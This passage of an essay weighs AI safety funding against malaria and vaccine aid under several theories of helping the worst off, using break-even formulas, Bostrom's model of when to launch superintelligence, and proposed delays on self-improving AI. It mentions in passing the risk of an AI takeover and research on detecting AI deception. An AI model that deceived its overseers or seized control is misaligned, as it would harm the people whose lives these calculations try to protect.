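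A donor who finds both approaches partly right could use Mongin and Pivato's mixture. With equal weights, safety research scores about 28.9 and aid 28.75. Aid scores higher only if prospects get more than about 77% of the weight.

Fleurbaey objects that mixing the two rules "adds up the drawbacks" of both, and the case of Adam and Bill supports him. An equal mixture favours the equal medicine, even though the risky medicine gives both children better prospects. A mixture that gives prospects more than about 86% of the weight favours the risky medicine, even though Teresa knows she would regret it whichever child was unlucky. No mixture avoids both complaints, so a donor who mixes the rules has to accept some of each.

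The size of the risk reduction can matter more than the choice of rule. If the research cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7% instead of 5%, aid would be the better choice under the ex ante rule, the ex post rule and every mixture of them.

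## Whether AI deaths among the poor close the gap

An AI catastrophe would kill poor people along with everyone else. Preventing one is the best way to help the worst-off person, though, only if the donor adds up losses across a very large group and expects money spent on AI safety to reduce the risk enough. Donors who compare people one at a time, or who put the very shortest lives first, still have good reason to choose aid.

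The argument that the two readings converge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst-off person is the one whose whole life goes worst, and an early death makes a life go worse.
2. An AI catastrophe would kill people who are already poor.
3. Lives that are both poor and short are among the worst that anybody has.
4. So a donor who puts the worst-off person first must put AI risk first too.

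The premises are reasonable, but they don't establish the conclusion. A catastrophe could be terrible for the poor without lowering the lowest level anyone reaches. Safety work could protect most poor people and still come too late for those who are worst off. It could also help the poor as a group, but less than spending the same money on aid would. For now, only people who are already alive will count.

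### Why the minimum stays the same

Some babies already die within minutes of birth, so an AI catastrophe would cut an enormous number of lives short but make none shorter than theirs. Strict maximin therefore ranks a world in which AI kills everyone as equal to one in which it kills nobody.

Hardly anyone could believe this, and the standard repair is leximin. Like maximin, leximin first compares the worst-off people in two outcomes. If they are equally badly off, it compares the second worst off, then the third, and so on until there is a difference. Formally, let u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ vₙ be the levels in the two outcomes. The first outcome is better if uᵢ > vᵢ at the smallest i where they differ.

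Rawls gave a version of this in *A Theory of Justice*, crediting Sen, that compares classes instead of individuals. A society first does the best it can for the lowest class, and considers the next class only when two arrangements are equally good for the lowest. Rawls called this the lexical difference principle because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. He doubted that real societies would ever need the extra steps, since an arrangement with large gains for the better off could usually be adjusted to give the worst off something too.

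The table below gives the length of four lives, in years. In the last column, AI kills everyone in two years.

| Person alive today | Humanity survives | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Newborn who will die today | 0 | 0 |
| One-year-old who will soon die of malaria | 1 | 1 |
| Poor girl aged 5 | 65 | 7 |
| Poor farmer aged 30 | 65 | 32 |

The outcomes tie at the first and second places. At the third, survival has 65 and the catastrophe has 7, so leximin favours survival. The same holds whenever a catastrophe shortens some lives and improves none, because no place in the list can then be higher with the catastrophe than without it.

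An exception arises if the person with the worst life of all has only suffering ahead. An early death would raise that person's lifetime total, so leximin would favour the catastrophe, however much it harmed the other eight billion people. This is a strong objection to any rule that gives the very worst off absolute priority.

### Children who would die first

Leximin ranks survival above extinction, but a donor needs to know whether safety research is better than aid, and that depends partly on timing. A one-year-old who dies of malaria this year gains nothing from research that prevents a catastrophe next year.

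Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Aid would save the one-year-old, who would then live to 60 unless the catastrophe happened. Safety research would halve the risk. The next table gives each person's expected years of life, and its last column shows an imaginary programme that removes the risk.

| Person | Neither | Aid | Safety research | No AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
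| One-year-old | 1 | 54.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Girl aged 5 | 59.2 | 59.2 | 62.1 | 65 |
| Farmer aged 30 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 63.4 | 65 |

Leximin ranks aid above safety research because the lists first differ at the second place, where aid scores 54.3 and safety research scores 1. It would rank aid above even the perfect programme, and adding another eight billion rows like the last two to the table would not change that. Ranking the lives within each future first and then averaging gives the same result.

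In practice, nobody knows which child malaria will kill. Suppose a donor can protect 571 one-year-olds, one of whom would otherwise die (roughly the ratio for a real malaria programme, as explained below). This protection adds only about 38 days to each child's life expectancy, whereas halving a 10% risk of catastrophe would add almost three years. A donor who judges by prospects should therefore choose safety research if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.18 percentage points, but a donor who judges by results should still choose aid, because without it one of the children will die at age one.

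In the earlier example of the poor adult and the rich newborn, judging by results favoured safety research because the catastrophe caused the shortest life. Here, someone who dies of malaria has a shorter life than anyone killed by the catastrophe.

The order could change if the catastrophe came very soon. If it came in three years, its youngest victims among people alive today would be three years old. They would have lived longer than a child who dies of malaria at one, but not as long as a child who dies of it at four. If the catastrophe came tomorrow, it would kill babies of every age, and preventing it would raise the bottom of the list. Counting children born between now and the catastrophe would have a similar effect, since some of them would be newborns when it came.

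Short forecasts therefore help the convergence argument, but less than one might expect. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". This statement gives no probability, and a takeover might not kill everyone. Even if he is right, about 15 million children under five will die in those three years if deaths continue at the 2024 rate, and safety research won't save them.

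An early catastrophe would also reduce what aid achieves, because a child saved from malaria might die in it. If saving a child normally adds 60 years of life, a 10% chance of catastrophe in three years reduces the expected gain to about 54 years. A 50% chance reduces it to about 32 years, which is roughly half the original benefit but still a great deal.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder that supports work on both AI risk and global health, says shorter AI timelines push it to spend a fixed health budget faster. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it expects that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid later. This reasoning concerns when to spend money already set aside for health and leaves open how much should go to health.

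### A formula for the break-even point

Under leximin, the number of people helped matters only if the options are tied for the worst off. A donor who thinks of the extreme poor as a group can compare the two causes more directly by asking which adds more to the group's average lifespan.

Aid saves a number of lives equal to the budget divided by the cost of saving one. Multiplying by the years each survivor gains gives the total number of years added, and dividing by the size of the group gives the average. Safety research adds to everyone's expected life the cut in the risk multiplied by the years that person would lose in a catastrophe. The two are equal when

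break-even risk reduction = (budget ÷ cost per life saved × years gained) ÷ (number of poor people × years each would lose)

In round numbers, if saving a life costs $5,000, a budget of $1 billion saves 200,000 people. If each gains 60 years, that is 12 million years of life. A catastrophe that took 40 years from each of 800 million poor people would destroy 32 billion. Spending the $1 billion on safety research would therefore save as many years in expectation if it cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.0375 percentage points (12 million divided by 32 billion).

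Better figures change this very little. The cost of saving a life comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the programmes that do the most good per dollar. *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates an average of $5,500 per life for mosquito nets from the Against Malaria Foundation, and $3,500 to $4,500 for GiveWell's other three top programmes. The World Bank counts 811 million people in extreme poverty, and the UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million.

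The number of years lost per death is harder to estimate. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) gives a worldwide life expectancy at birth of 73.3 years. Most people who die of malaria are young children in sub-Saharan Africa, where life expectancy is lower, so 60 years lost per child is still a fair guess. The guess of 40 years lost per poor person in an AI catastrophe could be too low, because the extreme poor are increasingly young, according to the World Bank's *How has the profile of extreme poverty changed over the last decade?*. But they would live some of their remaining years before a catastrophe came, which lowers the estimate.

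If saving a life costs $5,500 and there are 811 million poor people, the break-even point is 0.034 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,000. At that point, either programme would add an average of about five days to each poor person's expected life. Aid would give 60 years to one person in about 4,500 and nothing to the rest.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Break-even cut for $1 billion (percentage points) |
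|---|---|
| None | 0.034 |
| $3,500 per life saved | 0.053 |
| $10,000 per life saved | 0.018 |
| $20,000 per life saved | 0.009 |
| 50 years gained per life saved | 0.028 |
| 73 years gained per life saved | 0.041 |
| 826 million poor people | 0.033 |
| 30 years lost by each poor person | 0.045 |
| 50 years lost by each poor person | 0.027 |
| 8.3 billion people instead of the poor | 0.0033 |

Apart from the last row, the cost of saving a life matters most, and GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough". GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) estimates that $427 million of grants will save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. Some of that money went to grants not mainly intended to prevent deaths, and the 86,000 excludes any lives those grants save.

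Coefficient Giving's estimates suggest a higher cost. It has committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, nearly as much as in the previous ten years. It believes the earlier money saved over 100,000 lives, or roughly $10,000 per life. It predicts that the new money will enable tens of thousands more children to reach the age of five, so the cost per life could be higher still.

The $20,000 row probably understates the break-even point, because some of the money improves lives without saving them. Coefficient Giving, for example, recently granted $10.2 million to add iron to flour in India, which reduces anaemia. A better test is its minimum standard for health grants, which is one year of healthy life for every $100. At that rate, $1 billion buys 10 million healthy years, and the break-even point is 0.031 percentage points, close to the original answer. Until this year the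 standard was twice as demanding, which would have made the break-even point about 0.06 percentage points. As aid funding grows, the best opportunities run out and the break-even point for AI safety falls.

How much good safety research must do to match aid also depends on the kind of aid. GiveWell compares programmes with a benchmark, the value of extra spending by people living on $2.15 a day in 2017 prices. It now funds programmes that do at least six times as much good per dollar as the benchmark, and estimates that GiveDirectly's cash transfers do three to four times as much. A donor who accepts GiveWell's way of weighing income against lives should therefore expect cash to do half to two-thirds as much good per dollar as a grant that only just qualifies, so safety research would need to do less good per dollar to match cash than to match that grant.

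The formula also gives a year of life the same weight whoever receives it. A prioritarian would give more weight to years gained by a child who would otherwise die at two than to years gained by a farmer who has already lived to 40. If the child's years count double, the break-even point rises to 0.067 percentage points.

### What safety money achieves

To match aid for the extreme poor, $1 billion spent on safety research would have to remove about one three-hundredth of the risk if the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, or one-sixtieth if it is 2%. Neither sounds impossible, but no one can count the catastrophes that safety research has prevented, whereas GiveWell's researchers can count deaths in a trial of malaria medicine.

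*If contractualism, then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) reports a common assumption that efforts to reduce extinction risk might cut it by one basis point, which is 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. The paper is by Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares charitable causes, and doesn't give a price for this reduction. If the price is $1 billion, safety research does only about 30% as much for the extreme poor as aid does. Safety research would match aid if a basis point cost about $300 million.

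People interested in both causes have also posted rough estimates online. One is that $1 billion would reduce existential risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which is well short of the break-even point for the extreme poor. Another is that $8 billion to $20 billion would reduce it by about 0.6 percentage points over a century. That is 0.03 to 0.075 points per $1 billion, which ranges from slightly below the break-even point to about twice as high. These are guesses about existential risk in general, so they show little more than how much room there is for disagreement.

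Economists have found much higher spending on AI risk to be justified. Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he models, even when he gives no weight to future generations. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and reports that some of his cases justify spending over 20%.

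This doesn't show that safety research does more good than aid. Jones assumes people would pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, or $10 million per life. That is about 1,800 times what GiveWell estimates it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. A safety programme could therefore be well worth the money for Americans protecting themselves and still do far less good per dollar than nets. His result is a reason for governments to spend more on safety out of money that would never have gone to nets.

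### Counting everyone

So far the formula has left out over 90% of the people a catastrophe would kill. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) gives a UN projection of 8.30 billion people for July 2026. If each would lose 40 years of life, the break-even point falls about tenfold, to 0.0033 percentage points. Safety research would then beat aid even if cutting the risk by one basis point cost $3 billion.

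A donor can't add these people without changing the standard. Most of them aren't poor, and a rich 60-year-old who died in a catastrophe would already have had a longer life than many poor people get. But some, such as the rich two-year-old who ranked below the poor farmer, would be among the worst off by any measure that includes length of life. A donor who compares whole lives should therefore count many people above the poverty line, though not all equally.

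Giving even a small weight to people above the line has a large effect, because there are so many of them. If a year lost by someone above the line counts for a tenth as much as a year lost by someone below it, the break-even point is 0.017 percentage points, half what it is when only the poor count.

### Comparing one person with another

Some philosophers reject all of this adding up. Rethink Priorities considers contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it can't be justified to other people. On this view, people can object only on their own behalf, so five people with weak complaints can't combine them into one strong complaint.

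In Scanlon's example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks in a room that transmits the World Cup final. Stopping the shocks means interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. The broadcast should be interrupted, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's, however many millions are watching.

Rethink Priorities extends this to charity in three steps:

1. Preventing a few grave harms that are certain to happen should come before preventing any number of tiny ones.
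2. The same goes for risks. A large cut in one person's risk of death should come before tiny cuts in the same risk for any number of others.
3. Aid makes a larger difference to some people's risk of death than efforts to prevent extinction make to anyone's. So aid should come first.

In its example for the second step, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. A rescuer can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. Helping Amy prevents half a death on average and helping the others prevents two, but Amy's claim is fifty times as strong as any of theirs. Rethink Priorities thinks a contractualist should probably help Amy.

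This second step assumes that people's claims depend on their prospects before anyone knows what will happen. Scanlon preferred to judge claims by results. Rethink Priorities defends departing from his view partly by pointing to mass vaccination, which is in each person's interest beforehand even though the vaccine will seriously harm a few people. It adds that some people who judge by results have also concluded that aid should come before preventing extinction.

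GiveWell's figures allow a rough test of the third step. Seasonal malaria medicine costs about $7 per child protected and about $4,000 per life saved, so it prevents about one death for every 571 children and cuts each child's risk of dying by about 0.18 percentage points. A vaccination programme in northern Nigeria costs about $146 per infant and $4,500 per life saved, so it prevents about one death for every 31 infants and cuts each infant's risk by about 3 percentage points.

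Some children have stronger claims still. GiveWell's *Bringing Routine Vaccines Closer to Children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* estimates that, in the provinces where GiveWell has supported programmes, about one in 13 unvaccinated children dies of a vaccine-preventable disease before age five.

If $1 billion of safety research cuts everyone's risk of death by one basis point (0.01 percentage points), each person gains about 1/18 as much as a child gains from the malaria medicine, and about 1/300 as much as a child gains from vaccination.

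A donor's $10,000 would protect about 1,400 children with malaria medicine and save two or three of them. Spent on safety research at the same rate, the money would cut everyone's risk of death by one in a billion and prevent about eight deaths on average, fewer than one of them among the extreme poor. Someone who counts all deaths equally should choose safety research, while someone who compares people one at a time should choose the medicine.

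Rethink Priorities concedes that safety work "clearly beats" aid, even for a contractualist, if AI is likely enough to cause extinction within the lifetimes of people now alive and money can reduce that risk enough. It doubts that most people's views would lead to that conclusion, because estimates of the risk vary so much and a basis point is such a small reduction.

The risk of being tortured by AI could also give one person a stronger claim than any child with malaria. Rethink Priorities considers a person whose chance of being tortured for 50 years and then killed could be cut from 0.02% to 0.01%. This person may have a stronger claim than somebody whose chance of dying now could be cut from 20% to 10%. Torture by AI would also lower the minimum, which killing alone would not. But the chance of torture has to be high enough to matter, and Rethink Priorities finds it strained to tell a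 child with malaria that somebody's minute chance of torture came first.

### Replies to the person-by-person argument

Commenters on the post argued that contractualism doesn't support malaria nets either. One imagined a woman named Mary with a fatal disease that would cost $1 billion to cure. If every American paid about $3, nobody would have a complaint comparable to hers. Nets bought with the same money could save well over 100,000 people, but each of them has, beforehand, only a small chance of being saved by a net, so Mary's claim is the strongest. Another commenter made the same point with two missiles, one certain to kill a man named Bob and the other certain to kill 1,000 unknown people in large cities. Contractualism implies that we should save Bob rather than the 1,000.

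This objection is serious because the reason for preferring nets to safety research is also a reason for preferring Mary to nets. Bob Fischer, who wrote the post with an anonymous collaborator, replied that he was comparing only the charities donors usually consider, and that every moral theory has some terrible implications. He wanted to show what follows if contractualism is right, and that anyone who gives it some credence probably shouldn't put everything into reducing existential risk.

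A contractualist can relax the theory by letting many claims outweigh a stronger one if each is nearly as strong. Rethink Priorities allows this, and accepts that removing a 49% risk of death for each of 1,000 people could come before removing a 50% risk for one person. A contractualist then has to decide how weak a claim can be and still count. If any chance of death can count against any other, the 200,000 lives saved by nets outweigh Mary's. But the same rule lets eight billion people's tiny claims to protection from AI count against the children's. To support nets over both alternatives, a contractualist has to draw the line somewhere between the malaria medicine's 0.18 percentage points and safety research's 0.01, and it is hard to see why it belongs there.

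Another commenter pointed out that the size of the budget can change the answer. Extra money for malaria protects more children but can't reduce any child's risk below zero, whereas extra money for safety research can further reduce the risk to the same people. At a constant rate of one basis point per $1 billion, $18 billion would do as much for each person as malaria medicine does for a child, and about $320 billion would match the Nigerian vaccination programme. The rate wouldn't stay constant over such sums, but the point is a good one. A government can justify a very large safety programme to each citizen more easily than a donor can justify a $10,000 donation to safety research. It would be odd, though, if thousands of donors each had to choose aid when together they should have chosen safety research.

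### Which assumptions decide the matter

The final table combines the ways of comparing people with two guesses about what $1 billion of safety research achieves. The guesses are 0.01 percentage points (one basis point) and 0.05 percentage points, which is near the middle of the more optimistic estimate.

| How the donor compares people | Break-even cut (percentage points) | If the cut is 0.01 | If the cut is 0.05 |
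|---|---|---|---|
| The single shortest life | No cut is enough | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin, judged by results | No cut is enough | Aid | Aid |
| The strongest single claim | 0.18 or more | Aid | Aid |
| The average for the extreme poor | 0.034 | Aid | Safety research |
| Everyone equally | 0.0033 | Safety research | Safety research |

The leximin row assumes that the children whom aid saves would otherwise die younger than the catastrophe's victims. The next row uses the malaria medicine claim, the weaker of the two calculated above.

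If only deaths among the extreme poor count, the gap closes only on the optimistic guess. If everyone counts equally, it closes on either guess, but the standard is then no longer helping the worst off. Many donors will take a position in between, caring most about the poor but giving some weight to everyone else's deaths. If $1 billion buys one basis point of risk reduction, safety research is the better choice for these donors if they count a year lost by someone above the poverty line at least a quarter as much as a year lost by someone below it. Someone who would never give that much weight to the income of people above the line might well give it to their years of life.

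## Whether slowing AI would harm the worst off

Slowing AI could harm the worst off by delaying cures and economic growth that would have helped them. But a delay of a few months is worth that harm if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fraction of a percentage point. The calculations so far left out the harm from delay because they were based on the assumption that safety money pays for research that delays nothing. Researchers can look for ways to detect deception in one AI system while companies build the next, and all the poor lose is the aid that the same money would have bought. But a donor could fund a campaign for a law that makes companies wait. If AI would have produced a cheap cure for sickle-cell disease in 2032 and the law delays it until 2033, the law harms the people who die of the disease in between.

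Bostrom tries to weigh this kind of cost in his 2026 paper on when people should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Although he is best known for warning about extinction, he argues that even a high risk of it can be worth taking. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the patient runs a small risk of dying every day, and those risks add up. He rejects the popular comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to gamble on superintelligence are not safe either.

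### A gamble on a much longer life

Bostrom's simplest model offers two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the worldwide life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he supposes, new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

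(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The limit is 97% if quality stays the same and 98.6% if it doubles.

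The limit is high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. Most people also value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and his later models allow for this.

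### When waiting makes AI safer

The choice between now and never leaves out the most useful option, which is to launch later, after more safety work. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety work removes a fraction g of whatever risk remains each year. If r = −ln(1 − g), the delay that gives people the longest expected lives, in years, is

t = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, r is 0.105, the number in brackets is 1.07, and the best delay is about eight months. The table applies the formula to other cases.

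| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 10% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay makes sense when the starting risk from AI is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

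The model makes short waits look worse than they are by assuming that everybody has a 2.5% risk of dying each year. That rate fits an average of 40 years left to live, but the actual death rate is lower because most people alive today are not yet old. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Fewer than a third as many people would therefore die during a wait of a few months as the model implies.

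A more elaborate version of the model favours a pause once companies have a superintelligent system ready to deploy. Safety researchers can then test the system directly and use its abilities to speed up their work, whereas before that they have to work on weaker systems and guess what the real one will be like. Bostrom expects very fast safety progress for some weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, and much less after that. He sums up the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": build the system quickly, then hold it back for a few months or years.

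He adds that his models aren't policy advice, since nobody controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during it, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He finds a pause more attractive when the leading company gives up some of its lead, because that ends by itself when a competitor catches up. For a donor, the value of funding a campaign for delay therefore depends on the sort of delay it would produce.

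### Why the poor and the sick might want speed

People who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose if the launch of superintelligence goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. People who are old or very sick also can't wait ten years for the risk to fall. Bostrom concludes that a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off, should want superintelligence sooner than someone who counts everybody's interests equally.

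Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait for AI, on average, than people in rich countries. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this only narrows the gap in remaining years of life, because people in rich countries live so much longer.

The argument that slowing AI would harm the worst off depends on how a donor counts length of life. It is strongest if the people with the fewest years remaining are worst off. It reverses if nobody gains much by living past seventy, because the young then have much more to lose than the old have to gain. If total years matter, Bostrom admits that the effect in poor countries is unclear, because so many children die there that newborns have shorter expected lives than young adults who have survived childhood.

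### Whether the gains would reach the poor

All these models assume that everyone gets the longer life. Bostrom leaves aside who would gain most, though he mentions that citizens of the country leading in AI might do better than others. That is a serious omission for a donor who cares about the worst off, because many people still die of diseases that have been treatable for decades.

Suppose a successful launch gives a poor person only a chance s of getting the new treatments, and otherwise leaves them with the same 40 years. With L as the number of years a treated person has left, launching raises the poor person's life expectancy if

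(1 − x) × [s × L + (1 − s) × 40] > 40

| Chance that a poor person benefits | Highest risk worth taking if L is 1,400 | Highest risk worth taking if L is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.05% |

If the risk from AI is 10% and the possible gain is 1,400 extra years of life, a poor person needs only about one chance in 300 of getting those years for the gamble to be worthwhile. If the gain is 20 years, the chance must be more than one in five. So unequal access alone doesn't defeat the argument that slowing AI would harm the worst off, but it does if medical progress is also modest.

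When Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, readers questioned the 1,400 years. One said the number looked arbitrary and that a million or a billion would have made an immediate launch look right in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to make a point about life expectancy, but said that in his fuller models, which give less weight to distant years, an immediate launch isn't always best even if people would live for a billion years. That fairly answers the objection that everything depends on the exact figure, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it didn't, the gain might be closer to 20 years than to 1,400.

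Others asked why he treated superintelligence as the only way to avoid an early death. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but he thought progress had been slow so far and said expensive treatments would be unlikely to make much difference worldwide. Expensive treatments invented by AI would have the same problem unless AI also lowered their cost.

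Another reader thought the model omitted the worst result, in which a few powerful people control an obedient superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that servitude makes no economic sense once machines do every job better, and the reader answered that powerful people also enjoy dominating others. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely this is, but if it is a real possibility, a successful launch could leave the poor worse off than death would.

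### Consent and future generations

A patient can refuse surgery, but most people have no say in whether a company launches superintelligence. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's silence about consent shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests the support of a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum. He doubts that Bostrom would get that support. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

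Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong that although the patient makes the final decision about surgery, somebody can still work out the odds to help the patient decide. He also expects that the actual decision about AI will not come from an ideally fair process, so people need to know which decision to push for. His reply justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on it. Arguing that the extreme poor would benefit from the gamble is no substitute for asking them, and the objection is especially strong in their case because they have almost no influence over AI companies or the governments that regulate them.

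Häggström also objects that the paper considers only people who are already alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves future generations' interests for later work, but Häggström sees this as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for haste without taking responsibility for it. On LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not defend considering only existing people as the correct view. He considers it one part of a more plausible view, and thinks governments in practice come closer to considering only existing people than to counting all possible future people equally.

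Even a little concern for future people makes the best delay before launching AI much longer. One reader of Bostrom's post reran the model assuming people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and by the model's formula the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%.

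### Why a maximin donor might refuse the gamble

Giving extra weight to the worse off is different from protecting the lowest level anyone might reach. The table gives total years of life for three poor people: a sick woman of 70 with a year to live, a farmer of 30 and a girl of 5. Success adds 1,400 years to each person's present age, and a catastrophe kills them all today. The table leaves out all other dangers.

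| Person | No superintelligence | Success | Catastrophe | Highest risk worth taking (expected years) | Highest risk worth taking (strong priority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 70 | 71 | 1,470 | 70 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Farmer aged 30 | 65 | 1,430 | 30 | 97.5% | 45% |
| Girl aged 5 | 65 | 1,405 | 5 | 95.7% | 7.4% |

Under the strictest version of maximin, only the lowest number anywhere in the table matters. This rules out the launch at any risk above zero, because everyone gets at least 65 years without superintelligence, while the girl might get only 5 with it.

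Versions of maximin that use probabilities are more favourable to launching. If the risk is 10%, the girl can expect 1,265 years, so both ex ante and ex post maximin support launching, but only because she shares in the gains. If success leaves the poor with the lives they would have had anyway, her expected total falls from 65 years to 59, and both rules oppose the launch.

The last column shows that a prioritarian can refuse too. There, a life of n years scores −1/n, so an extra year counts 143 times as much for someone who would die at 5 as for someone who would die at 65. On this scale a 10% risk is too high for the girl, though the woman should still accept almost any risk. Bostrom's argument gives extra weight to people who are already badly off. A donor who judges by results must also give extra weight to people whom the catastrophe would leave badly off, and children who die at 5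 are among the worst off.

### The cost of a 90-day wait

Current proposals for slowing AI are much more modest than never building it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that new laws include "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He opposes a general pause, partly because he expects AI to bring great benefits in medicine and poverty reduction. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which the newspaper takes as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies.

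At 170,000 deaths a day, about 15.3 million people, or 0.18% of humanity, would die during a 90-day wait. If AI would have saved all of them without the wait, the wait would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.18 percentage points, or about 1 in 540, to save as many lives as were lost. The final column below shows the case where AI would have saved only a tenth of them.

| Wait | Deaths in that time | Break-even cut if AI would have prevented all of them (percentage points) | Break-even cut if it would have prevented a tenth |
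|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.4 million | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 60 days | 10.2 million | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 90 days | 15.3 million | 0.18 | 0.018 |

These break-even figures hardly depend on how long people would live after a successful launch. If a launch would give people 1,400 years of life, those who die during the wait lose those years, but so does everyone who dies in a catastrophe.

At today's death rate, a single 90-day wait could lead to at most 15.3 million deaths. Some people would still die in accidents and wars, and AI could not prevent the other deaths at once, because new medicines need clinical trials, factories and clinics. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If the wait pushed every cure back by 90 days, it would still lead to those deaths, but later. But if trials and factories limit how soon cures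 arrive, the wait might delay them only slightly.

AI development would also continue during the 90-day wait. Companies could still sell the new model and let doctors and scientists use it, and their engineers could keep building its successor with older models. The Straits Times reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If a new model speeds up the work no more than that, doing without it for 90 days sets progress back by 45 days at most, which halves the maximum loss to under 8 million lives. A much more powerful model might speed up the work more. The delays would also add up, because each new frontier model would require another wait.

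Whether a 90-day delay would cut the risk enough depends on how quickly safety work progresses. If the risk is 10%, safety work has to remove about 7% of that risk a year for the delay to prevent as much harm as it could at most cause. If the risk is 2%, it has to remove about a third a year. Bostrom expects much faster progress than that in the first months after a system exists, although he has no data from a real superintelligence. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. That work is useful, but it doesn't measure how much the chance of a catastrophe fell.

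Among those who die during the wait, children are the worst off if we compare whole lives. At the 2024 rate, about 1.2 million children under five die every 90 days. Most of them need cheap treatments that already exist, and donors can pay for those treatments whether or not AI companies wait.

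## Counting people who will exist only if humanity survives

If a donor counts everyone who will ever live, helping the worst-off person can become a reason to welcome extinction, because it would prevent the very bad lives that some future people will have. Most ways to avoid this conclusion also stop future people from counting in favour of survival.

So far, this report has treated extinction as bad mainly because of what it would do to people who are already alive. Kellis and Torres (2025) distinguish three views in *How Might Health Care Think About the Ethics of Human Extinction?* Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only in the ways that any catastrophe is, such as the suffering and early deaths it causes. Further-loss views hold that the end of humanity is an additional loss. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity died out. Few people who want to help the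 worst off would expect to end up as pro-extinctionists.

### From the difference principle to extinction

The argument comes from a reader's comment on *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. The reader thinks that Rawls's difference principle would endorse extinction, for roughly these reasons:

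1. Some future people will probably have bad lives.
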